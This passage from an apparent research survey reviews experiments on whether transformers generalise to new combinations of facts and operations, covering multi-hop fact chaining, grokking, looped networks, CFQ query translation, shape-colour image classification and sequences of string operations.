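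A curriculum also helps pretrained models on a related task. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to choose the next step of a proof from premises in the prompt. On problems that required looking ahead by up to 256 steps, the model reached 98% with a curriculum and levelled off at about 45% without one, for the same amount of computation. A generator supplied unlimited examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the 45%. At up to 128 steps, both methods reached 98%, but training without a curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation.

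### Looped networks need fewer questions

The network's design also affects how much training data it needs. In a looped transformer, the input goes through the same layers several times before the model answers. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused the three-hop task with 800,000 possible questions and trained on between 2.5% and 25% of them. Six-layer networks that looped two or four times generally learned the task from fewer distinct questions than the same network without loops. The researchers conjecture that an ordinary network has to learn the same kind of lookup separately in different layers, while a looped one can reuse it.

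Kohli and colleagues got much better results with looped networks and a curriculum. Their data had 200 entities and 10 relations, and each relation paired the entities one to one to prevent the shortcut described above. They trained on 15,000 questions for each number of hops. For four hops, that is less than 1% of the 2,000,000 possible questions, whereas Yao and colleagues needed 16% on their smaller data set. One network took more than 1.3 million training steps to master questions of up to four hops. It then quickly learned to answer new questions of up to 19 hops, again with 15,000 training questions at each length.

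The tenfold growth per hop therefore applies to an ordinary transformer trained on one length of question for a limited time, not to multi-hop questions in general. Kohli and colleagues changed the network, the order of training and its duration together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. In their experiments, ordinary four-layer networks got no further than two or three hops. Deeper ordinary networks did better, but not as well as looped networks that applied the same total number of layers.

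### Adding questions to real data

Real collections of facts rarely come with so many questions. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, worked with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia that has about one multi-step question for every two facts. The grokking experiment described earlier had suggested that a model needs at least 3.6 such questions per fact. They therefore used a language model to write more of both:

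| Type of question | Original facts | Original multi-step questions | Facts after additions | Multi-step questions after additions | Questions per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 | 60 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition | 200 | 100 | 800 | 5,000 | 6.25 |

Comparison questions ask, for example, whether two places are in the same country. Composition questions chain facts, as in the experiments above. A small GPT-2-style model, trained from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps, scored 93% on in-distribution composition questions and 7% on composition questions that chained facts not used in any training question. The corresponding scores for comparison questions were 100% and 96%. The abstract's figure of 95–100% therefore applies only to comparison, where guessing yes or no may score about 50%.

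The 93% score is some evidence that adding questions can work outside a wholly invented world, but it is weaker evidence than the results of Yao and colleagues. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three runs. They also describe their in-distribution test in one place as requiring new combinations of facts and in another as reusing combinations from training. If some of the combinations had appeared in training, memory could account for part of the score. Nearly all of the final questions were also synthetic.

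A fixed number of questions per fact also does not seem to be enough for longer chains. Four-hop questions in Yao and colleagues' larger data set draw on 8,000 facts, so their model still failed with 125 questions per fact and succeeded only with 250.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that the wording of extra training text strongly affected a model's accuracy on two-hop questions, which combine two facts. The model was trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of the training text combined two facts, either naming the person who links them or leaving that person out. After fine-tuning on two-hop questions about some of these people, the model answered questions about others. Accuracy was 2% when the combined text always named the linking person, 54% to 71% when it never did, and up to 76% when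 it included both kinds. The combined text also covered the test people, so some correct answers may have come from recall.

### Why this counts as in-distribution

Karmim and colleagues describe the result of Yao and colleagues as in-distribution, and Kohli and colleagues use the same label for their own version of the test. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests in the same way. The test is in-distribution because Yao and colleagues list every possible question of a given length, then divide the list at random into training and test questions. This makes the term for the difference between training and test problems essentially zero in the bound on test loss given earlier, and the remaining error can shrink as the data grow.

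The accuracies in the first table are therefore all in-distribution, and the gap that closes is between questions the model trained on and new questions of the same kind. The experiment still answers an important doubt about answer-only training by showing that final answers alone can teach a model to chain four facts without writing anything down. It doesn't show that more data would help with a different kind of question.

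Success also depends on how the training questions use each fact. Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that a model could use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if some training question had already used it there. Random sampling meets this condition in the data of Yao and colleagues, because almost every fact appears many times at its place in the chain. A model that learns from ordinary text would need multi-hop questions about nearly every fact it might have to combine. Even 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built for multi-hop questions, had only one question for every two facts.

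## Facts never used in a multi-step training question

In the experiments above, random sampling put almost every fact into some multi-step training question. When researchers leave particular facts out of those questions, an ordinary transformer still learns those facts but can't chain them. More training data of the same kind doesn't help.

### Zero accuracy however much the data grows

The best-known version of this test is the grokking experiment of Wang, Yue and colleagues. Their invented world has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 facts per entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. They withhold 5% of these, or 2,000 facts, from the two-hop training questions, so the model sees them only individually. The training questions use the other 38,000 facts, and each test question chains two withheld facts.

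The entities and relations in the test are all familiar from two-hop training questions, and only the particular facts are new to this use. Even so, the eight-layer model never learned to answer the test questions:

| What increased | New combinations of familiar facts | Combinations of withheld facts |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, to 2 million steps | Accuracy rose from 9.2% to nearly 100% | 0% |
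| Two-hop questions per familiar fact, up to 18 | Model learned in fewer steps | 0% |
| Number of entities, with questions per fact held at 9 | Little change in the number of passes needed | 0% |
| Size of the model | Model learned in fewer steps | No improvement |

The second row is the most informative because its training set includes almost every possible two-hop question that uses only familiar facts. Each familiar fact can start about 19 such questions, so there are about 722,000 in all. At 18 per fact, the training set contains 684,000 of them, or roughly 95%, and shifted accuracy is still zero. This is case C from the invented scaling curves at the start, where the gap widens as in-distribution accuracy improves, then stays at about 100 points.

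The second and third rows also separate the effect of training set size from that of the ratio of composed questions to atomic facts, which usually grow together. Adding questions about the same facts reduces the number of passes the model needs to learn, but enlarging the training set by adding entities at a fixed ratio does not. Earlier accounts of grokking had proposed that a model starts to generalise once its training set passes a critical size. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the ratio matters more.

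### Why generalisation comes late

Their explanation of grokking depends on how much the model has to store. With 7.2 two-hop questions per familiar fact, there would be 273,600 questions in total. A model that memorises every answer has to store these and the 40,000 facts, or 313,600 items. A model that chains facts has to store the 40,000 facts and, for reasons given below, a second copy of up to 38,000 of them, or at most 78,000 items.

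The model memorises first, so it fits the training set long before it can answer new questions. But training continues to favour solutions that need less storage, partly through weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero. The chaining method gradually replaces memorisation, and accuracy on new combinations rises. As we would expect if this explanation is right, accuracy improved sooner with stronger weight decay.

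Memorising takes more items as the ratio of questions to facts rises. At 18 questions per fact, it would take 724,000 items, while chaining would still take at most 78,000. At that ratio, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set, so there was almost no delay before it generalised.

### Three ways to look up an answer

The second copy of the facts is also the likely reason for the failure on withheld ones. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compare three methods a network could use for a question such as "In what year was Barack's wife born?":

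- A table of whole questions stores the answer, 1964, under the complete question.
- Two separate lookups find Michelle in one store of facts, then find her year of birth in another.
- One reusable lookup finds Michelle, then goes back to the same store for her year of birth.

The methods differ in what they must store and which new questions they can answer. The storage figures below are for every two-hop question about 1,000 people with 17 relations each.

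| Method | Answers to store | New combinations of familiar facts | Facts seen only singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of whole questions | 289,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Two separate lookups | 34,000 | Succeeds | Fails |
| One reusable lookup | 17,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the middle row matches the results of Wang, Yue and colleagues. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, and information passes through the layers in one direction. Once the lower layers have identified Michelle, the model can't return to them to look up her year of birth. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and training puts one there only if a training question uses the fact as its second step. Extra questions about other people don't add Michelle's year of birth to the upper layers, so the scaling curve stays flat.

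Measurements inside the network support this. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that the model had identified the middle entity (Michelle, in the example) by layer 5 of 8, and that the upper layers then used it to find the answer. When the question used withheld facts, layer 5 still held the right middle entity, so the failure came after the first lookup.

Johnston and colleagues tested the same idea by measuring storage. Earlier work had found that a transformer can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter. They trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people, and compared how much the models learned with how much storage each method would require. The results best fitted two separate lookups. When the models wrote out the middle person before answering, the results fitted storing a single copy of each fact.

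This evidence is indirect. The models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter in the simpler task of recalling single facts, so the standard of comparison is itself uncertain. Simple classifiers trained to read the middle person from the network's internal states also did hardly better on models that seemed to chain facts than on models that had memorised whole questions.

In more direct tests, they removed parts of two-hop questions from training, such as particular people, relations or facts, but kept all the single-fact questions. No answer-only model could answer two-hop questions containing a removed part, although models did answer new questions whose parts had all appeared in the right positions in training questions.

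When each person had only 4 relations instead of 17, some small models never learned to answer two-hop questions with two lookups. They filled their capacity with memorised two-hop answers and had no room to learn the single facts. They failed even on new combinations of familiar facts. Training therefore does not always produce a method that needs less storage, even when one exists.

### Withheld facts in the first or second step

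Ye and colleagues used the same numbers of facts and questions as Wang, Yue and colleagues, but also tested questions that combined one withheld fact with one familiar fact. After very long training, the model could use a withheld fact as the first step but still not as the second, whereas a network with two separate stores should fail in both cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds that success depends on whether the second fact is familiar as a second step.

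Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the opening tokens that the two kinds of training example share. Their model receives a single fact as "Barack, wife" and a two-hop question as "Barack, wife, year of birth". In this kind of transformer, the internal state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the state at "wife" is identical in both. Training on the single fact therefore shapes the state that the two-hop question starts from. The second step doesn't benefit in this way, because the model is given Michelle's name in the single fact about her but has to start from its own internal representation of her in the two-hop question.

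Johnston and colleagues found a different result, since their models also failed when the withheld fact came first. The format of the questions might explain this. Their single-fact questions end with a question mark, so the model can look up the answer at that token. In a two-hop question, the text continues after the first relation, and the model would have to look up the middle person before the question mark. Their models were also smaller, which could matter.

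Ye and colleagues' model learned to use withheld facts in the first step when they withheld 20% of the facts, but not when they withheld 50% or 70%. In three-hop questions, the model could use a withheld fact only at the start. A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, also learned to use withheld facts in the first step, but its accuracy fluctuated a lot.

### Why comparison questions are easier

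The same kind of transformer can use withheld facts when it doesn't have to chain them. Wang, Yue and colleagues gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to answer whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. They withheld 10% of the facts from the training questions. With long training, the model also learned to compare entities using the withheld facts.

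The two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other. The lower layers find each entity's age at the position of its name, and the upper layers compare the two ages. Both lookups can use the same copy of the facts, which the model already has from learning each fact on its own. The upper layers only need to be able to compare 20 possible values, which are the same for every entity. On Wikipedia-based questions, Abramov and colleagues' model did far better at comparing withheld facts than at chaining them, which fits this account.

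*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to four tasks and withheld entities instead of individual facts. The models learned every fact about all 1,000 entities, but the multi-step training questions involved only 900 of them, and the test questions only the other 100. The table gives accuracy on the withheld entities after up to 200,000 training steps, with 12.6 multi-step questions per atomic fact. Every model scored 1.00 on the 900 entities used in multi-step training.

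| Task | Answer-only training | Trace training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: which of three entities has the highest or lowest value? | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sorting three entities by value | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Sorting four entities by value | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Composition: two-hop questions | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection: which entity meets two conditions? | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Comparison is the only task here where more data clearly helps an answer-only model with withheld entities. Pengmei and colleagues fitted a curve to each training run to estimate where accuracy would level off. When the task was to find the highest of three values, the estimate rose from 0.60 with 3.6 questions per fact to 0.71 with 7.2 and 0.99 with 12.6. The estimates are rough (one of the others is 1.05, and accuracy can't exceed 1), but the improvement is large.

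Sorting is harder to explain. A model could look up all the values side by side, as in comparison, so one copy of the facts should be enough. Yet the answer-only scores are what random ordering would give, which is one correct answer in 6 (17%) for three entities and one in 24 (4%) for four. Pengmei and colleagues say they gave partial credit for each correctly placed entity. In that case, random ordering would score 33% and 25%, and the models did worse. Under either scoring method, there is no sign that the models could sort withheld entities.

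Sorting may have been harder partly because it used a wider range of values. Its values ran from 0 to 100, while those for comparison ran from 0 to 20, so a sorting model had many more pairs of values to learn to put in order. When Pengmei and colleagues widened the range for comparison to run from −20 to 20, the estimated ceiling for finding the highest of three fell from 0.99 to 0.83. This drop is consistent with the explanation but is far too small to account for a score of 0.18.

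The paper also reports sorting curves that level off between 0.74 and 0.91 and rise sooner with more data. It doesn't state which kind of training produced them, but the answer-only scores are so low that the curves must come from trace-trained models. So they don't show that more data helps answer-only sorting.

Both kinds of training failed on intersection. The trace-trained models could write out the entities that met each condition, even for withheld entities, but almost never picked the one on both lists, so looking up the facts correctly was not enough.

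### Networks that reuse their layers

If composition fails because the upper layers lack a copy of the withheld facts, a network that uses the same layers for both steps should do better. Wang, Yue and colleagues tried this by sharing weights between the first four and last four layers of their model. With 12.6 two-hop questions per familiar fact, the model began to answer questions about withheld facts, though much later than questions about familiar ones.

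Kohli and colleagues had the same kind of success with a looped transformer, trained on 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. Their model sent the input through the same four layers two, four or eight times. It learned to use the withheld facts after about 7,000 passes over the data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice, stayed at zero accuracy on questions that use these facts. Both models trained on the same questions, so those questions must have contained enough information to learn a rule that also works for withheld facts.

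Looping doesn't always work so well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) used two groups of 500 entities, with no facts connecting the groups. A looped transformer learned every fact in both groups, but all its two-hop training questions came from the first. It scored 71.1% on new questions about the first group and only 8.3% on questions about the second.

The first loop nearly always found the right middle entity, but the second loop received it in the wrong form. The second loop had learned to look up facts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Instead, it received an internal state that pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.27 to the right embedding (1 would be a perfect match). When Fu and colleagues replaced this state with an equal blend of itself and the embedding, accuracy on both groups approached 100% without further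 training, so the second step had lacked only a usable input. They built this correction into a new network, DiscoLoop, which learned the task almost perfectly.

That result depends on details of the set-up. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used the same kind of two-group world but wrote the facts and questions as short sentences. An ordinary transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop all scored 1.2% or less on the second group. None scored above 32% on new questions about the first group, so they had not properly learned even the familiar task.

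Zhang and Chen suspect that DiscoLoop works out the answer to a single-fact question in the first loop and copies it in the second, so these questions no longer train the second loop to look up facts. When they blocked the copying and went back to the original symbolic format, the network scored 97% and 100% in two runs. This shows that the modified design can work, but it doesn't prove that copying caused the failure on sentences.

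Zhang and Chen also designed their own looped networks, called Baton, which pass the middle entity to the second loop as an embedding and restrict what the answer position can copy. Two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% on the second group when the loss counted only the answer token. When the loss counted every token, including those in the question, as is normal for language models, one of these two versions failed completely. The other reached an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49% by the end of training. It could still recall both facts but increasingly went wrong in the second step, and they did not find out why.

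Experiments on looped networks closer to practical language models are less conclusive. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that a single extra loop improves accuracy on withheld facts in both natural-language and symbolic tasks. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two pretrained looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, mainly on questions whose facts are in the prompt. Those questions don't test whether a model can chain facts stored in its weights.

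More data may matter again once the network can reuse its layers. The two clear successes with plain layer sharing or looping had 12.6 and about 6.8 two-hop questions per atomic fact. The experiments where plain looping did badly had only two per fact in the group that supplied the questions, and Zhang and Chen still saw no success when they doubled this to four. But those experiments also withheld a whole separate group of entities instead of scattered facts, which may be a harder test. Raising the ratio in those experiments from two to about seven without changing the network would help show how much of the difference comes from the data.

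## New combinations of operations: more examples or more varied ones

All the multi-hop questions above use one operation, looking up a fact. Many other tasks combine different operations, such as sorting the letters of a word and then keeping only its vowels. To prepare a model for combinations missing from its training data, one can add more examples of the combinations already there (volume) or add examples of other combinations (variety).

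In most experiments, making the training examples more varied helps far more than adding more of them. But variety tends to help only when the new tasks differ in the same ways that the training examples differ from one another. In the strictest test, answer-only models scored zero on new sequences of operations even after training on 80% of all possible sequences.

### Translating questions into database queries

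*-CFQ* (Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment. It builds on Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a task in which a model translates an English question such as "Who influenced M2's female editor?", where M2 stands for a name, into a database query. A program generates the questions from a few hundred rules and records which rules went into each one, so researchers can make training and test sets that use each rule about equally often but combine the rules differently. Compound divergence measures how much the combinations differ between the two sets, and is 0 for a random split.

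Keysers and colleagues, who created CFQ, found that a transformer trained on about 100,000 examples scored over 98% at a divergence of 0 and under 20% at 0.7. Tsarkov and colleagues varied the number of training examples from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000, keeping model size and training steps fixed. On random splits, the error rate began to level off at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples. When the test combinations differed from those in training, the error rate fell slowly at first, then faster, and was still falling at the largest training sets.

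More data therefore kept helping for longer on the shifted test than on the familiar one, unlike in the subsequence experiment. But even at a divergence of 0.2, the error rate at the largest sizes was still about ten times as high as on a random split.

Part of the steady gain may come from variety, which increased with the number of questions. The task is also easier than most answer-only tasks, because the query is many tokens long and spells out much of the question's structure, so the model doesn't have to work out everything before its first token.

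Tsarkov and colleagues found that enlarging the grammar raised the model's error rate. They added 191 rules, mostly for new words and properties, to a base set of 192. In a separate test they added only 17, mostly for new sentence structures, and the error rate rose more. With both kinds of rule, it levelled off at about three times that of the base set, however many training examples the model had. The splits were random, so the extra errors came from the larger language rather than from a shift between training and test data.

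Training on questions from a wider language also gave only limited help with the original one. Adding a much larger number of related questions to 100,000 from the base set made the model worse at the base questions. The number of training steps was fixed, so the model spent fewer of them on base questions. When at least half of the training examples came from the base set, the extra questions mostly helped, but only up to a point.

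Tsarkov and colleagues suspected that a larger model would delay the levelling-off on random splits, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough on new combinations. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues on similar translation tasks. Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

### Combinations of shape and colour

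Images make it easier to separate volume from variety, because one can produce thousands of different pictures of the same combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, train networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as shape and colour. Each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in k training combinations. There are n × k combinations in training, which leaves n × (n − k) for the test. With n = 4 and k = 2, the design looks like this:

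| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | train | train | test | test |
| Circle | test | train | train | test |
| Triangle | test | test | train | train |
| Star | train | test | test | train |

The training pictures include every shape and every colour, and only the pairings in the test are new. Other features, such as position and rotation, vary from picture to picture.

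In the basic experiment, n was 3 and k was 2. A standard image network, ResNet-50, scored close to 100% on the trained combinations. On new ones, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 points for the worst-affected attributes, but in each data set it fell by only 3 to 17 points for at least one attribute. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test itself, which inflates the reported accuracy and so makes the failures more convincing.

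Some of these scores are worse than guessing. Digit recognition fell by about 78 points to little more than 20%, while guessing among the three possible digits would score 33%. This is probably because each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training, so a network can use the colour to rule out the third, which is always the right answer in the test.

To test volume, Uselis and colleagues used n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the number of training images fourfold, to 30,000 on two data sets and as many as 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. But the choice of k = 1 nearly guarantees this result. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can name the shape from the colour alone and make no mistakes in training, however many red squares and blue circles are added.

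A further experiment avoids this weakness. It uses photographs of real objects with k = 2, so colour no longer determines shape. More images of the same combinations still didn't help.

Variety did help, even with the number of images fixed. With 60,000 images of coloured digits, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on new combinations after training on 40% of the possible combinations, and 95.1% after training on 80%. A vision transformer went from 71.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy also rose with the number of values per attribute, even when k stayed the same and the network therefore trained on a smaller share of the possible combinations.

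The amount of variety required was large. On most of the data sets, accuracy on new combinations passed 90% only when training covered more than three-quarters of the grid. In theory, far less could be enough. Suppose the network represents each picture as a shape vector plus a colour vector. It can then work out the red circle in the table above, which is missing from training, from three combinations that are there:

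red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

Uselis and colleagues prove that a simple classifier can get every new combination right after training on just two combinations per value, if the representations are of this kind and their vectors don't overlap too much. The networks came close to such representations only after training on most of the grid. Pretraining helped but didn't remove the need for variety. The accuracy of a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, rose from 70% to 95% on new combinations of abstract shapes as the share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 93%.

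Image classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that few methods did better on new photographs than this trend would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Miller and colleagues (2021) found a nearly linear relation between the two accuracies, on a suitable scale, across many data sets, though not for every kind of shift. Fang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, was unusually robust mainly because of the variety of its training images, not their number. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend. The networks in the shape-and-colour experiments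 also departed from it, since they had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on new combinations.

### Scaling the number of tasks

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) increased the data and the size of the model, and this alone was enough for their networks to learn to handle new combinations. Their conclusion about scale seems opposite to the previous paper's, but the two teams increased different things, so the papers agree more than their titles suggest.

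In the main experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, a task is a small function from one list of numbers to another. The function's weights are the sum of a few weight matrices, called modules, drawn from a fixed stock. Choosing three modules from 16 gives 560 combinations. A plain feed-forward network receives an input and a description of the task, and learns from the correct outputs alone. The network is then tested on combinations it did not see in training.

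The network gets fresh inputs throughout training, so it never runs out of examples of a trained combination. The researchers instead increased the number of different combinations, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity, and performance on new combinations improved. The number of combinations the network needed grew more slowly than the number possible, and this relation was even more favourable for transformers. Given enough combinations, larger networks did better, although they also had more capacity to memorise.

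The score in these experiments is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. With 16 modules in groups of three, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 on new combinations. It made little difference whether the network got the task description as a list of the modules, an instruction in words or a few worked examples.

The training combinations also had to meet certain conditions:

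- Every module has to appear somewhere in training.
- No group of modules may appear only with each other. Otherwise, two different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data, and nothing in the data tells the network which set is right.
- No module should be very rare. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones noticeably lowered the score.

The volume test on images breaks the second condition when k = 1. Red appears only with squares and blue only with circles, so a model can't tell from the data which label refers to the colour. With k = 2, the combinations form a single chain that links every value to every other. Redhardt and colleagues would therefore predict the failure at k = 1.

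The studies differ on how much variety a network needs. The image networks needed to train on most of the grid, whereas Redhardt and colleagues had success with a small share of the combinations when the total was large. Most of the image grids were small, with at most 14 values for each attribute, and the required share may well fall as the number of possible combinations grows, as it did for the multi-hop questions. The scoring also differs, because an R² of 0.95 allows small errors in every output, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

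The task also suits a network that has to answer at once. The modules add together, so their order doesn't matter and none depends on another's result. Comparing two people's ages was easier than chaining facts for a similar reason. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the combinations of M modules to within an error ε using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to 1/√ε + M. The number needed to memorise the combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task.

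### Six operations in new orders

Sequences are harder because each operation works on the result of the one before. Pruthi and colleagues tested two sets of six operations. The first set works on strings of letters:

- shift every letter one place forward in the alphabet
- sort the letters
- keep only the vowels
- return the most common letter (or the alphabetically first, if there is a tie)
- join two strings
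- join two strings and drop repeated letters

The second set consists of six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter of the alphabet with another.

Each sequence applies two to six of the operations, with no repeats. There are 720 possible sequences of six operations, split into 576 for training and 144 for testing, and 30 possible sequences of two, split into 24 and 6. Every main experiment used 100,000 training examples, divided equally among the training sequences. The models were small three-layer transformers, trained either on final outputs alone or on the output of every step.

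Answer-only models scored between 90% and 100% on new strings when they had trained on the sequence of operations. On new sequences, their accuracy was often high with the string operations, especially for sequences of four to six operations, but exactly 0% at every length with the substitution tables. Trace-trained models were close to perfect on both sets of operations.

### When a new sequence is an old function

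Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by the equivalent sequences mentioned earlier, a property they call composition equivalence. Take the string "dcfoji":

| Sequence | After the first operation | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then keep vowels | cdfijo | io |
| Keep vowels, then sort | oi | io |
| Shift, then keep vowels | edgpkj | e |
| Keep vowels, then shift | oi | pj |

The first two sequences are equivalent, and the last two are not. Random substitution tables almost never produce the same function when applied in two different orders, so equivalence doesn't help a model trained on them.

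When the researchers added a "do nothing" operation to the six substitution tables, answer-only accuracy on new sequences rose from zero to nearly 100%. Each order of the six tables now had seven versions, depending on where the extra operation went, and a random split nearly always put some of the seven in the training set. A model typically needed to see four or five versions of an order before it could answer the rest.

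For the string operations, the researchers had to estimate which sequences were equivalent. They ran every pair on 1,000 random strings and linked two sequences if their outputs matched often enough. They then put linked sequences into the same class and compared two kinds of split. In one, no class appeared in both training and test. In the other, every test class also appeared in training. The table gives answer-only accuracy for sequences of six operations:

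| Share of strings on which outputs must match | No classes shared | All classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column shows how much a model could gain by copying the most similar training sequence. In the 50% row, no test sequence agrees with any training sequence on more than half of the strings, so copying could score no more than about 50%. The model scored 28%. In the 75% and 95% rows, it scored 68% and 84%, also below the limits for copying. Only the first row's score exceeds its limit, by a few points. (Elsewhere, Pruthi and colleagues give the accuracy in that row as about 1%.) The model could have reached all of these scores without combining operations in a new way.

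But the near-zero score in the first row has a weakness. Matching on 1% of strings is a very loose standard for linking two sequences, and links can form long chains, so all 720 sequences fall into just 14 classes. In the paper's examples, sequences in the same class tend to end with the same operations. Keeping whole classes out of training may therefore also keep out certain endings, which is a different kind of shift. The zero on substitution tables is cleaner evidence because that split was random.

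### Why more examples didn't help

The main experiments always use 100,000 training examples, but an appendix varies the number of examples per sequence. With few examples, the answer-only models did poorly even on new strings for trained sequences. More examples fixed this, but accuracy on new sequences of substitution tables stayed at 0%, so the generalisation gap widened as the training set grew, as in case C of the invented curves.

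This result is compatible with the success on two-hop questions because the experiment with substitution tables uses a stricter split. The tasks themselves are similar. Applying two substitution tables to a letter is much like looking up two facts in a row, and the model practises each table in both positions. But the test pairs of tables are new, whereas a new two-hop question usually combined two relations that the model had already seen together, such as "the teacher of the instructor", and changed only the person.

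The storage argument from the previous section suggests another reason. Any sequence of substitutions is equivalent to a single table with 26 entries, so memorising the 24 training sequences of length two takes 24 × 26 = 624 entries. Chaining the six substitution tables, with a separate copy of each for each step, takes 2 × 6 × 26 = 312. This saves only half the storage, compared with about three-quarters in the grokking experiment, so training may do little to shift the model from memorising to chaining.

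With six operations the saving is much larger, 936 entries instead of 14,976. But the model then has to make six lookups in a row, and the main models have only three layers. Transformers with 12 layers showed the same pattern of results, so depth can't be the only obstacle.

Pruthi and colleagues did not test a larger set of operations, except by adding "do nothing". With 50 substitution tables there would be 2,450 ordered pairs, and memorising every pair would take far more storage than chaining the tables. The experiment therefore rules out a benefit from more examples of the same sequences, but not from many more operations. That kind of variety helped in the experiments on images and modules.

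### Operations in unfamiliar positions

A training set can include every operation and still leave gaps. If sorting never comes first in training, the model has no practice at sorting the original string. Pruthi and colleagues call this module coverage and measure the difference between training and test at each position. For a sequence of k operations,

D = (1/k) × the sum, over all positions and operations, of p × log(p/q)

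where p is how often the operation takes that position in the test and q is how often it does so in training. D is 0 if the frequencies are the same, and infinite if the test puts an operation where training never did.

As D rose, accuracy fell for both answer-only and trace-trained models. Some of the fall came from a loss of variety. In one series of runs, the strongest sampling bias cut the number of different sequences from 360 to 50. To control for this, the researchers also trained models on equally few sequences without the bias. Unfamiliar positions still lowered accuracy, though by less on the string operations.

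The multi-hop experiments showed a similar requirement for facts in the second hop. Randomly sampled data usually meets both requirements, but data from ordinary use may not, because people tend to write operations in certain orders.

### A test on real programs

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for composition equivalence in real code. They fine-tuned Meta's pretrained language model Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Different people's solutions to the same problem compute the same function in different ways, so they are equivalent in the same sense as the sequences above.

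The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on 100,000 examples, adding four of the six solutions for none of the problems in the first version, five in the second and all nine in the third. The test included the remaining solutions. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other solutions to the same problems, and very little when it didn't. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model wasn't just using the name to recall the function.

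For a few problems, accuracy improved even without the extra solutions. The researchers suggest that some other programs in the training set may have had a similar structure. They also note that they couldn't control the length or structure of real programs, so equivalence may not be the only cause of the gains. The sample was also small, at nine problems. Still, the result suggests a benchmark of "new" programs can overstate a model's ability if the training data contain other programs that do the same thing.

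### Varied instructions

The wording of the task can also vary across training examples. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two puzzles. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means fine-tuning on example answers.) In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In General Points, the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. The paper compares several kinds of training, including two that use only answers and some that use reasoning traces.

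One answer-only version always gives the same instructions. In Sokoban the moves are "up", "down", "left" and "right", and in General Points the jack, queen and king each count as 10. The other version varies them. For each Sokoban example, it picks four random words to stand for the moves and explains them in the prompt. For General Points, it gives the picture cards various values. These are the success rates:

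| Puzzle and model | Instructions in training | Familiar puzzles | New instructions | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0% | 19–64% |
| | Varied | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0% | 8–53% |
| | Varied | 91% | 85–91% | 12–47% |
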